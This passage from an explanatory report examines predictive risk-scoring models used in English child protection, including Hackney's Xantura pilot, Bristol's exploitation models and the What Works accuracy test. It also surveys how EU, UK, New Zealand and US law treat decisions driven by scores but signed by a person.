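Hackney did not tell families that it was using their records in this way, arguing that telling them could prejudice the process. Their only means of finding out was a general privacy notice online, and they could not opt out. The council at first refused to name the data it used because Xantura considered the details commercially sensitive. Hackney Citizen's *Hackney Council pays £360k to data firm whose software profiles troubled families* reports that the council paid the company a total of £361,400.

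It is unclear whether the alerts affected any of these families. In early 2018 the council reported that some alerts had led to early help, but that October it said that they did "not prompt any action" and that the software was only running alongside normal work.

### Why Hackney dropped the system

The software had flagged about 350 families by autumn 2018, and according to one published account, 80% of its alerts were valid. But the council later disclosed that the alerts had identified only seven children who would benefit from early help and whom it did not already know about (Hackney Citizen, *Town Hall drops pilot programme profiling families without their knowledge*, 2019).

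These figures are compatible. If a family's records include truancy, domestic abuse and a youth offence, a social worker will probably agree that an alert about them is valid, but will often know about the family already. A high share of valid alerts therefore doesn't show that a system is useful. Xantura's original design was supposed to find the 20 highest-risk families that social workers were not working with. The company later said it was developing an approach that shared data only about families already involved with a professional. This was less intrusive, but it also reduced how much new information the software could provide.

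Hackney and its funders spent about £52,000 for each of the seven children, if all the money went on this system. That is roughly what Liddicott said a year in care cost. There is no evidence that any of the seven would otherwise have gone into care.

The council ended the pilot in 2019. It said it had less data than expected, that the quality varied, and that the results were not useful enough to justify spending more. Wajid Shafiq, Xantura's chief executive, gave a different account in his article *Data sharing, supported by machine learning, can deliver better outcomes*. He wrote that the models had worked about as well as those the company was running elsewhere, but that "several wider issues" had made them hard to use. He also dated the end of the work to 2017, although the council was still describing a live trial in October 2018.

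An evaluation could settle this disagreement, but Hackney cited commercial confidentiality when Gillies and colleagues asked for one. Southwark sent them a document that described a Xantura system's poor accuracy and the council's decision to stop using it. Tower Hamlets tried a similar Xantura system and cancelled it.

### Bristol's database and exploitation models

Bristol built its own system, the Think Family Database. In 2015 a small team of council and police staff moved into one of the city's police stations and began to combine public records on local families. The database started in 2016 and came to hold records on almost half a million people, including police intelligence and data on housing, mental health, teenage pregnancies and free school meals. The team did not ask for consent, because it relied on the agencies' legal duties to protect children. Residents could not opt out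 at first, but the council later offered the option in its tax letters.

The best account of what happened next is a 2026 investigation for WIRED magazine and the newsroom Liberty Investigates. In it, Wilding and Burgess, in *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn’t be trusted*, draw on hundreds of pages of documents released under public records laws. (Liberty, the campaign group that owns the newsroom, supports a Bristol man's legal case against the police over a related system.)

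A police data scientist led the work on the models. The first model estimated which children were at risk of sexual exploitation. The charity Barnardo's supplied anonymised data on 1,000 children who had been sexually abused, and the model looked for children with similar characteristics. Persistent absence from school, mental health concerns and an official record of being "in need" all raised a child's score. So did links to other children thought to be vulnerable, or to people thought likely to exploit them. A second model, introduced in 2019, covered criminal exploitation, such as the use of children to carry drugs. It used data on rent arrears and free school meals, so a family's poverty could affect a child's score. By 2021 the team also had models for violence and for leaving school without a job or a place in education or training.

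### How Bristol's workers saw the scores

The models produced ranked lists of children. Bristol's managers told Community Care in 2019 that if a child came near the top, the professional leading the child's case received one email suggesting a review of the support plan. A short paragraph beside each score explained the reasons for it.

The developers were worried about automation bias from the start. *Data Scores as Governance* (Dencik, Hintz and colleagues, 2018) quotes one data scientist as saying that when workers see a number next to a name, "they think it must be right because the computer's told me that". The team therefore avoided red, amber and green colours and did not label anyone "high risk". It also worried about feedback loops, since contact with the police raised a child's score and a high score might lead a worker to call the police. But nobody had checked how the scores affected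 frontline decisions, which the team blamed on a lack of resources.

The team also had to overcome resistance from some workers, who already had more families in difficulty than they could help and asked, "what's the point of finding even more people?" The data scientist asked the team's ethics board whom the council should choose if it had a list of 100 people and could help only ten.

Gary Davies, the former police officer who led the team, says the danger of workers relying on the scores never materialised, because "they didn't understand it and they didn't value it". Most of the children with the highest scores already had a social worker. Debbie Watson, a University of Bristol professor who has studied the project since 2022, believes that the scores "seriously impacted some young people", but the records that might show who is right are missing.

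### Why staff stopped trusting the models

In 2023 Bristol and neighbouring Somerset, which was planning a similar system, commissioned a review from the non-profit Social Finance. The reviewers found that the database itself, which brought together records from several agencies, helped child protection staff and could lead to quicker responses. They called the risk models the "weakest element" of the project.

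Staff had noticed the models getting worse and had described them as "not fit for operational use". Some children who should have been on the lists were missing. One employee complained by email that recent victims of sexual offences scored lower on the sexual exploitation model than people who had committed burglaries.

The Social Finance reviewers traced the decline to a change in the data. The police wanted to score children across their whole area, which covers five councils, but the data-sharing agreements they needed stalled. The police stopped using Bristol's council data and relied on their own. Suppose a 14-year-old girl starts missing school, has mental health problems and spends time with an older man, but has never come to the attention of the police. The original model could have picked up the first two signs, but a model limited to police records would have no information about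 her.

Missing council data can't be the whole reason why the burglars scored higher, because the police have records of both burglars and victims of sexual offences. The model may have given offending too much weight, but nobody can check, because the reviewers who tried to test the models could not find the source code or the list of variables. Bristol had chosen to build the system itself partly so that staff would not have to work with a black box.

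The developers had also told Dencik and colleagues that the software would give a warning if a model's accuracy fell too far. There is no public record of whether it did.

Staff comments in the review suggest two reactions to a poor list. One employee used to check the details of all 30 names, but it took so long that they "kind of stopped doing that". This resembles algorithm aversion, although it was also sensible to ignore a list that had become inaccurate. Another described girls who were being criminally exploited but did not appear on the list: "they don't come up, we don't talk about them cause they don't fit". This is closer to an error of omission, even though some staff knew about the girls. A few quotations can't show how common either reaction was.

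### What the council and the police say

The council had stopped using both exploitation models by June 2023 but did not announce it. Neither the council nor the police appears to have kept a record of the decision. Anyone who received unnecessary attention, or was left without help, because of their score would have great difficulty finding out.

Bristol City Council declined an interview and did not answer WIRED's detailed questions. Christine Townsend, who chairs its committee for children and young people, said in a statement that the current administration uses predictive analytics only to identify children at risk of being out of education, employment or training after they finish school. She added that analytics "has never replaced professional human judgment or decision-making".

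Avon and Somerset Police also declined interviews. The force said it scores each model on its performance and that "where issues are identified, they will be updated or turned off". It released performance data for 13 of its models, covering risks such as going missing, antisocial behaviour and becoming a victim of crime. Eticas, which had audited the Latin American model described earlier, reviewed the figures for WIRED and concluded that most of the models wrongly flagged a high proportion of people. For more than three years, over nine in ten of the people flagged by a burglary model were false positives. The police said they had never used that model and that an automatic process had kept testing it.

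According to the force's website, an ethics group reviews each data science project. When WIRED asked, a spokesperson said the group had never met, because no model had raised a potential ethical issue. The force now says it is looking for an independent party to review its models.

Years earlier, a police inspector had told Dencik and colleagues about one such issue, the pressure towards defensive practice. If officers concentrate on a man with a lower score and a man with a higher score kills somebody, she asked, "where is the defenceability around that?" She could understand why some colleagues felt they had to follow the score. Cathy Ashley, who runs the charity Family Rights Group, expects social workers to feel the same pressure. She told Community Care that a social worker who wanted to leave a child at home would hesitate if the software showed an amber warning, for fear of being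 blamed later.

### The What Works test

Hackney and Bristol published very little about how accurate their models were. What Works for Children's Social Care tried to fill this gap by building models for four councils over 18 months and publishing the results, good or bad, in September 2020. *Machine learning in children's services* (Clayton, Sanders and colleagues, 2021) summarises the test.

Social work staff in each council chose two outcomes that would help them with a real decision, for a total of eight. Two were almost the same, so they share a row in this table.

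| Point at which the model makes its prediction | Outcome it predicts |
|---|---|
| Council closes a case with no further action | Someone contacts the council again within 12 months, and the child then gets a protection plan or enters care |
| Council closes a case with no further action | The case is open again within 12 months, but without a protection plan or care |
| Someone contacts the council about a child (two predictions) | Child gets a protection plan or enters care within 6 to 12 months |
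| Referral starts | The open case leads to a protection plan, care, adoption or a similar step between three months and two years later |
| Family finishes early help | Someone refers the child to statutory services within 12 months |
| Social worker completes an assessment | Child gets a protection plan within 1 to 12 months |
| Social worker completes an assessment | Child enters care within 1 to 12 months |

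The researchers trained the models on three to seven years of the councils' records and tested them on cases left out of the training data. They compared four designs to see whether case notes helped and how well a model performed when trained only on earlier data, as it would have to be in practice. Eight outcomes and four designs would make 32 models, but the published summary gives the number as 24, with no explanation for the difference.

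Before starting, the researchers decided that a model would need an "average precision" above 0.65 to count as a success. To calculate this, one ranks the children from the highest predicted risk to the lowest and goes down the list. At each child who really had the outcome, one works out what share of the children so far had it, and then takes the average of those shares:

average precision = (1/*r*₁ + 2/*r*₂ + … + *n*/*r*ₙ) / *n*

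Here *n* is the number of children with the outcome, and *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on are their positions in the list. Suppose 2 children out of 100 have the outcome, and the model ranks them 5th and 10th. The average precision is (1/5 + 2/10) / 2, or 0.20. The AUC is 0.94, because both children rank above almost all the others. When an outcome is rare, average precision reflects how many false alarms a worker would meet at the top of the list much better than the AUC does.

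None of the 24 models reached an average precision of 0.65. Ten had an AUC above 0.65, but the researchers called that an "easy win" because most children were not at risk and the models could easily identify many of them.

On average the models missed four out of five children at risk, and six out of ten of their flags were wrong, according to Community Care's *‘No evidence’ machine learning works well in children’s social care, study finds*. If 50 out of 1,000 children will have the outcome, a model with these error rates would flag 25 children, 10 of them correctly, and miss 40 of the 50. A flagged child's risk would be 40%, compared with 5% for the whole group. But a worker would learn almost nothing from the absence of a flag, because an unflagged child's risk would still be about 4%. Clayton and colleagues were therefore concerned that social workers might drop a valid worry about a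 child because the model had not flagged the case.

### How high the bar was

The researchers considered 0.65 a low benchmark and would have wanted a higher figure before anyone used a model, but it was still hard to reach for outcomes this rare. Seven of the eight occurred in only 2% to 7% of cases. Random guessing gives an average precision about equal to the outcome's frequency, so a model could do several times better than guessing and still fall far below 0.65. Allegheny County's model would almost certainly have failed too, since fewer than half of the children with its highest score later enter care.

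The test is therefore strong evidence against using such models to decide which cases are safe to close. It is weaker evidence against using them to choose a few files for a second look, where a flag that is right 40% of the time could be useful. The test also didn't compare the models with social workers, who might have missed as many children or more.

Shafiq of Xantura objected that the test used only records from children's social care, without school attendance, youth offending or information about the wider family. He said that one of his company's models predicted which children in the child protection system would go into care within 6 to 12 months, and that it was right more than 80% of the time and identified 77% of cases. High precision is easier to achieve for those children, because they are probably much more likely to enter care than all the children someone contacts a council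 about. He gave no data that would let others check the figures, although Sanders had asked companies to publish this kind of evidence.

### What the text of case notes added

The researchers used language-processing software to turn social workers' reports and assessments into variables for the models. These case notes contain details that databases leave out, such as how a parent behaved during a visit. Adding them improved accuracy for some outcomes and reduced it for others.

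This surprised Sanders, because he and his colleagues at the Behavioural Insights Team, a former government unit, had found in an earlier study of a single borough that text helped quite a lot. He suggested that text dates quickly, because staff leave, record systems change and councils adopt new ways of working. A phrase that signalled serious concern in 2015 might be routine by 2019. If so, adding older notes wouldn't help. The researchers concluded that going further back in time was unlikely to improve the models, but that adding more cases might improve just over half of them.

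Notes also contain their writers' opinions. Ashley warned that software trained on them could reproduce social workers' prejudices about race and class. The researchers polled 129 social workers for the project and found little enthusiasm for any use of prediction. Only 26% supported the most popular use, finding families who might need early help, and 34% thought social workers should not use prediction at all.

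### What is in use in 2026

Bristol still runs its model for young people who may end up out of education and work. This seems to be the only child-related risk model that an English council has recently confirmed using, though others may well exist.

The public information on other councils is several years old. In 2020 Achieving for Children, which runs children's services for three councils in and near west London, was testing a model to read case notes and flag children who might need protection. The organisation expected results by early 2021, but none appear to be public. By 2021 Brent had a dashboard that identified and tracked young people at risk of exploitation by gangs. Hammersmith and Fulham had stopped using a model that predicted which children would enter care, and was concentrating on youth offending instead.

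Xantura has also found customers outside child protection. Barking and Dagenham used its software to predict homelessness, under a contract worth £1.25 million. Part of Xantura's fee was to come from savings it identified itself, which gave it a reason to overestimate them.

The central government's *Guidance for developing data analytics tools* (2024) advises councils that build such tools for children's social care, and covers data quality, bias, testing and procurement. There is still no national list of the tools in use. No English council appears to have published the accuracy of a child protection model in live use, or to have run a randomised trial like those in Colorado. As a result, there is no good measure of whether English social workers make better or worse decisions with these tools.

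## The law on decisions made by a score and signed by a person

Agencies usually defend their risk scores by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. Some of the strongest rights against automated decisions apply only if no person was meaningfully involved, so a family that wants to challenge a decision may first have to establish whether the worker or the software made it.

Suppose a neighbour reports shouting from the home of a couple with two young children. The software wrongly matches the father to the records of another man of the same name, who has a conviction for assault, and gives the family a score of 19 out of 20. With the right records, the score would have been 7. A worker who would otherwise have closed the referral approves an investigation. The investigator interviews the children at school, visits the home and finds nothing wrong.

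The mistaken identity is the parents' best ground for complaint. If the software had calculated 19 from the right records, the score could still have been a false alarm, but there would have been no factual error to correct.

### Three degrees of automation

| Degree | What the worker does | Closest example |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation | Nothing before the decision takes effect | New York City's model picks which investigations get an extra review |
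| Default | Has to act to stop the decision | Allegheny County's high-risk protocol |
| Score as information | Decides, with the score as one piece of evidence | Screening meetings in Douglas County |

None of the agencies described here lets software open an investigation or remove a child by itself. But the first row is still relevant when a model lists families for staff to review. Staff decide what to do about the families on the list, but the software alone excludes everyone else.

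The hardest cases for the law are those in which a worker lets a default decision stand, because the agency's records can look the same whether the worker read the whole file and agreed or only clicked "approve".

### European Union: when a score is itself a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. A child protection agency would normally need such a law. The GDPR's preamble, which guides courts but doesn't bind them, adds that a solely automated decision "should not concern a child".

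A decision can fall under Article 22 even if a person signs it. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of a German woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its clients made the lending decisions and that it made none itself.

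The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the credit agency wouldn't have to explain its score because it hadn't made the decision, and the lender couldn't explain the score because it didn't know how the agency had calculated it.

The German court had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse the loan. A 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog, a legal website, points out that the ruling depended on this factual finding. Research on how workers respond to risk scores could therefore become legal evidence.

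But it isn't obvious which figure a court should use. In Allegheny County, staff screened in 82% of high-risk protocol children, up from 51% before the tool, which is high but not "almost all". If the tool caused the whole increase, and never led staff to close a referral they would have investigated, it changed the decision for 31 of every 49 children (63%) whose referrals staff would otherwise have closed. A lawyer for the family could cite that 63%, and a lawyer for the agency could cite the 18% of referrals that staff still closed. A score shown only as information, as in Douglas County, would almost certainly fall outside the ruling.

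The court's argument about a gap applies well to a council that buys scores from a company and doesn't know how they work. It applies less well to an agency that builds its own model, because that agency can explain both the score and the decision.

An Austrian case is closer to child protection because a public agency used its own score. Austria's employment service developed a system that scored jobseekers' prospects, and the data protection authority banned it in 2020. A lower court overturned the ban, but the Supreme Administrative Court sent the case back two weeks after the SCHUFA ruling, in a decision that Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco (2025) analyse. In September 2025 the lower court again found the system lawful because advisers kept full authority over the decision, according to Eurofound's *Austrian court BVwG rules Public Employment Service AMS algorithm complies with GDPR* (2025).

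Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a legal report for London's councils, lists the safeguards that counted in the employment service's favour. They included training advisers to judge independently, keeping records, discussing the result with the jobseeker and offering an independent review. Most child protection agencies could provide the training and keep the records, but few discuss a score with the family.

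### Is child protection on the AI Act's high-risk list?

The duties in the EU's AI Act depend on what a system is for, unlike the GDPR rights, which depend on how much a person contributed to the decision. Adding a human reviewer doesn't take a system off the Act's high-risk list.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand the output, override it and stay aware of automation bias. This is an unusually direct response to workers deferring to wrong scores. But being aware of the bias doesn't stop workers from following a score to protect themselves from blame, and Article 14 doesn't itself require an agency to measure how often its staff follow wrong scores.

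None of the list's eight areas is child protection. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat the list as exhaustive, so a child protection score counts only if it fits one of the entries. Three come close:

- **Essential public assistance and services.** This entry covers systems that assess whether people are eligible for help, or that grant or withdraw it. The draft includes social services, and gives a system that prioritises home care as an example. A model that rations family support would probably qualify. An investigation is harder to fit in, because it is something the agency imposes, although in Denmark a referral can also lead to support.
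- **Risk of becoming a victim of crime.** This describes much of what a child protection score does, but the entry applies only to systems used by law enforcement authorities or on their behalf. It would probably cover a police model like Bristol's for sexual exploitation if an EU country used one. A municipality's own model would probably fall outside it.
- **Help for judges.** The draft accepts that social services may act on a court's behalf when the court commissions a report from them. A score used to interpret the facts for such a report could therefore be high-risk, even if the same score at the hotline was not.

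Oddly, a model used to offer families home visits could then be subject to stricter duties than one used to send investigators to their homes. The Commission could avoid this by reading "services" broadly in the final guidelines, but courts would ultimately decide what the word means.

The classification matters to families because the Act requires an agency to tell people when it uses a listed high-risk system to help make decisions about them. They can also ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly harms them. The Act's exemption for minor tasks doesn't cover systems that profile individuals, so it wouldn't spare a risk score that fits an entry on the high-risk list.

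These duties are not yet in force. An amendment has postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

The AI Act's bans have applied since February 2025, and one of them may affect child protection. It prohibits "social scoring" that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to unfavourable treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* give the example of an agency that profiles families to find children at risk. The agency uses parents' mental health, unemployment and behaviour in unrelated settings, and takes children away even over trivial matters such as missed doctors' appointments.

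Some of this resembles the plan for which Gladsaxe in Denmark sought an exemption, but the treatment there would have been much milder because the help was to be voluntary. Gladsaxe also planned to add a human assessment, but that isn't a complete defence, because the ban can still apply if the score plays a sufficiently important part in the decision. An investigation that follows a real referral and uses records relevant to the child's safety would probably be lawful.

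If the invented family lived in Denmark and their municipality had adopted a score, the parents could ask for the personal data the municipality held about them. That data would in principle include the score, though national law can restrict access in child protection cases. They could also have the other man's conviction removed from the father's record. If the score counted as an automated decision, they would be entitled to an explanation of the model's logic. Shoosmiths report that in February 2025 the EU's top court required such explanations to describe intelligibly "the procedure and principles actually applied".

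All this depends on the parents knowing that there is something to ask for, and nobody told the families in the Danish pilot.

### United Kingdom: what counts as meaningful human involvement

Britain kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* loosened its version of Article 22. The new rules came fully into force on 5 February 2026. Previously, an organisation could make a significant decision by software alone only under one of the exceptions. It can now generally do so if it has an ordinary legal basis for using the data, but it must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a person intervene.

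The law still sets stricter limits on fully automated decisions that use sensitive information such as health or ethnicity. An authority needs either the person's explicit consent, or a substantial public interest together with a contract or law that requires or authorises the decision. Bristol's model for scoring the risk of sexual exploitation used mental health concerns, so fully automated decisions based on it would face these limits.

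Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, explains the phrase in draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). ("ADM" is automated decision-making.) The person should:

- review the decision while they can still change it
- have the authority and discretion to change it
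- consider the relevant information
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks

The ICO expects this in every case, not just in occasional spot checks. Many workers in Allegheny County and Douglas County would struggle with the last item, because they knew little about how their tools worked. Yet they often disagreed with the scores. Someone who decides from the file and ignores the score has plenty of control over the decision without understanding the model, so it would be strange to call that decision automated.

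Workload isn't on the list either. A supervisor with a few minutes for each referral may have full authority to reject a score but no time to find a reason. A court could treat an impossible caseload as evidence that the supervisor's involvement was not meaningful. The Act also lets ministers specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement in particular kinds of case.

The guidance isn't binding. The ICO must also prepare a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which courts will have to take into account in relevant cases, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026).

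If the invented family lives in England and the worker approved the investigation without reading the file, the council should treat the decision as automated and tell the parents about it. But the council itself first judges whether its worker's involvement was meaningful. If it wrongly decides that the involvement was meaningful, it won't send the notice that would have prompted the parents to disagree.

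The parents have other rights that don't depend on that judgement. They can ask for their data, although the council can withhold social work records if disclosure would be likely to cause serious harm. They can have the father's record corrected, complain to the ICO and seek compensation for damage. Shoosmiths also describe a general right to object when a public body uses personal data for a public task. If the parents object, the council must stop using the data unless it has compelling grounds to continue. The need to protect a child would often be enough, but it wouldn't justify relying on another man's conviction.

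Equality law may help a family find out how a score works. In a 2020 case about police facial recognition, which Shoosmiths cite, the Court of Appeal held that a manufacturer's commercial secrecy didn't excuse the police from checking the software for bias. Hackney had given a similar reason for refusing to name the data in its profiling system. The ruling suggests that such secrecy doesn't excuse a council from checking for bias either, though it gives parents no automatic right to the details.

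It is still difficult to find out whether a council uses a score. Councils, unlike central government departments, do not have to publish records of the algorithms they use in public decisions.

### New Zealand: a broad promise and enforceable access rights

New Zealand's Algorithm Charter, introduced in 2020, covers all three degrees of automation. Agencies that sign it promise to explain in plain English how they use algorithms, check their data for bias and explain the role people play. They also promise to provide a way to challenge decisions "informed by algorithms", which includes decisions where a worker only consulted a score. Oranga Tamariki, the child protection ministry, has signed it. But the charter is voluntary, and a family can't sue an agency for breaking it.

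The Privacy Act 2020 is enforceable but has no equivalent of Article 22. It gives people the right to see and correct information about themselves, and requires agencies to take reasonable steps to check information before using it. If an agency refuses a correction, the person can have a statement of the correction they wanted attached to the record. People can complain to the Privacy Commissioner and can then go to a tribunal, which can award damages. The Official Information Act also lets people ask a government department for written reasons for a decision it has made about them.

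For the invented family, these general rights could be more useful than a special rule on automation, because the parents wouldn't have to show that the software made the decision. If Oranga Tamariki used a score, they could ask the ministry why it had opened an investigation, and an honest answer would include the score if it was one of the reasons. They could then ask for the records behind the score and find the other man's conviction. The ministry could withhold some details, for example to protect the neighbour who made the report. The parents would still have to think of asking, and a worker influenced by a score without realising it might leave it out of the reasons.

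### United States: hearings that may never mention the score

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22. The Constitution requires due process before a state deprives someone of liberty, and the Supreme Court has long treated raising one's children as part of that liberty. To decide how much process someone is due, courts use the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about disability benefits. They weigh the person's interest, the risk of a mistake and how far extra safeguards would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

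The Constitution protects parents much better against a removal than against an investigation. Parents can contest the evidence for a removal before a judge, but in *Watterson v. Page* (1993), a federal appeals court held that the right to family integrity doesn't include a right to be free from child abuse investigations. A screening score is used to help decide whether to investigate, the stage where families have the least constitutional protection. Parents can usually refuse to let an investigator in without a court order, except in an emergency, but they would be responding to the visit without knowing about the score.

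Courts have ruled differently on other kinds of score. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court let a judge consider a defendant's risk score at sentencing, even though its maker kept the weights secret, provided that the score didn't determine the sentence. In 2017, a federal judge let Houston teachers take a due process claim to trial because they could lose their jobs over secret scores they couldn't check. An agency would cite *Loomis* and emphasise its worker's discretion, while a family would cite the Houston case. The family's argument would be stronger if the score had triggered the investigation by default.

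No court in the countries covered here has issued a well-known ruling on whether a family may see or contest a child protection score. Family courts often sit in private, so a local decision could easily have gone unnoticed.

Parents can also challenge a score under disability law. The Americans with Disabilities Act and section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act prohibit public agencies from discriminating against disabled people. Under federal guidance from 2015, both laws apply to child protection, and agencies should assess each parent individually instead of relying on generalisations about a disability. A score that rises because a parent has used mental health services is open to such a challenge, and the Justice Department's inquiry in Allegheny County concerned possible disability discrimination. However, the parent would have to know that the model used records of those services, and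 the agency could argue that the records improved the model's predictions about children's safety.

State and local disclosure rules mostly require agencies to tell the public about their tools, not to tell families their scores. Connecticut requires a public inventory of the AI systems used by state agencies, including its child protection department. California's inventory of high-risk systems also covers state agencies, but counties run child protection there. New York City's annual list names the model its child protection agency uses but does not identify the families the model flags.

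In Allegheny County, an investigator would have to tell the invented family what the neighbour had alleged, because federal funding rules require this at first contact. The investigator couldn't tell them about the score of 19, because only hotline staff see it. Parents can appeal against an official finding of abuse or neglect, but this investigation found nothing, so these parents would have nothing to appeal and no hearing at which the score might come up.

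In New York City, the model would score the family only after the investigation had begun. The other man's conviction, mistakenly listed on the father's record, could lead to extra interviews and calls to relatives, but neither the caseworker nor the parents' lawyer would know that the model had flagged the case. Even if the case reached court, the parents could dispute only the evidence the agency presented there. The conviction could stay on the father's record and raise the family's score again the next time somebody reported them.
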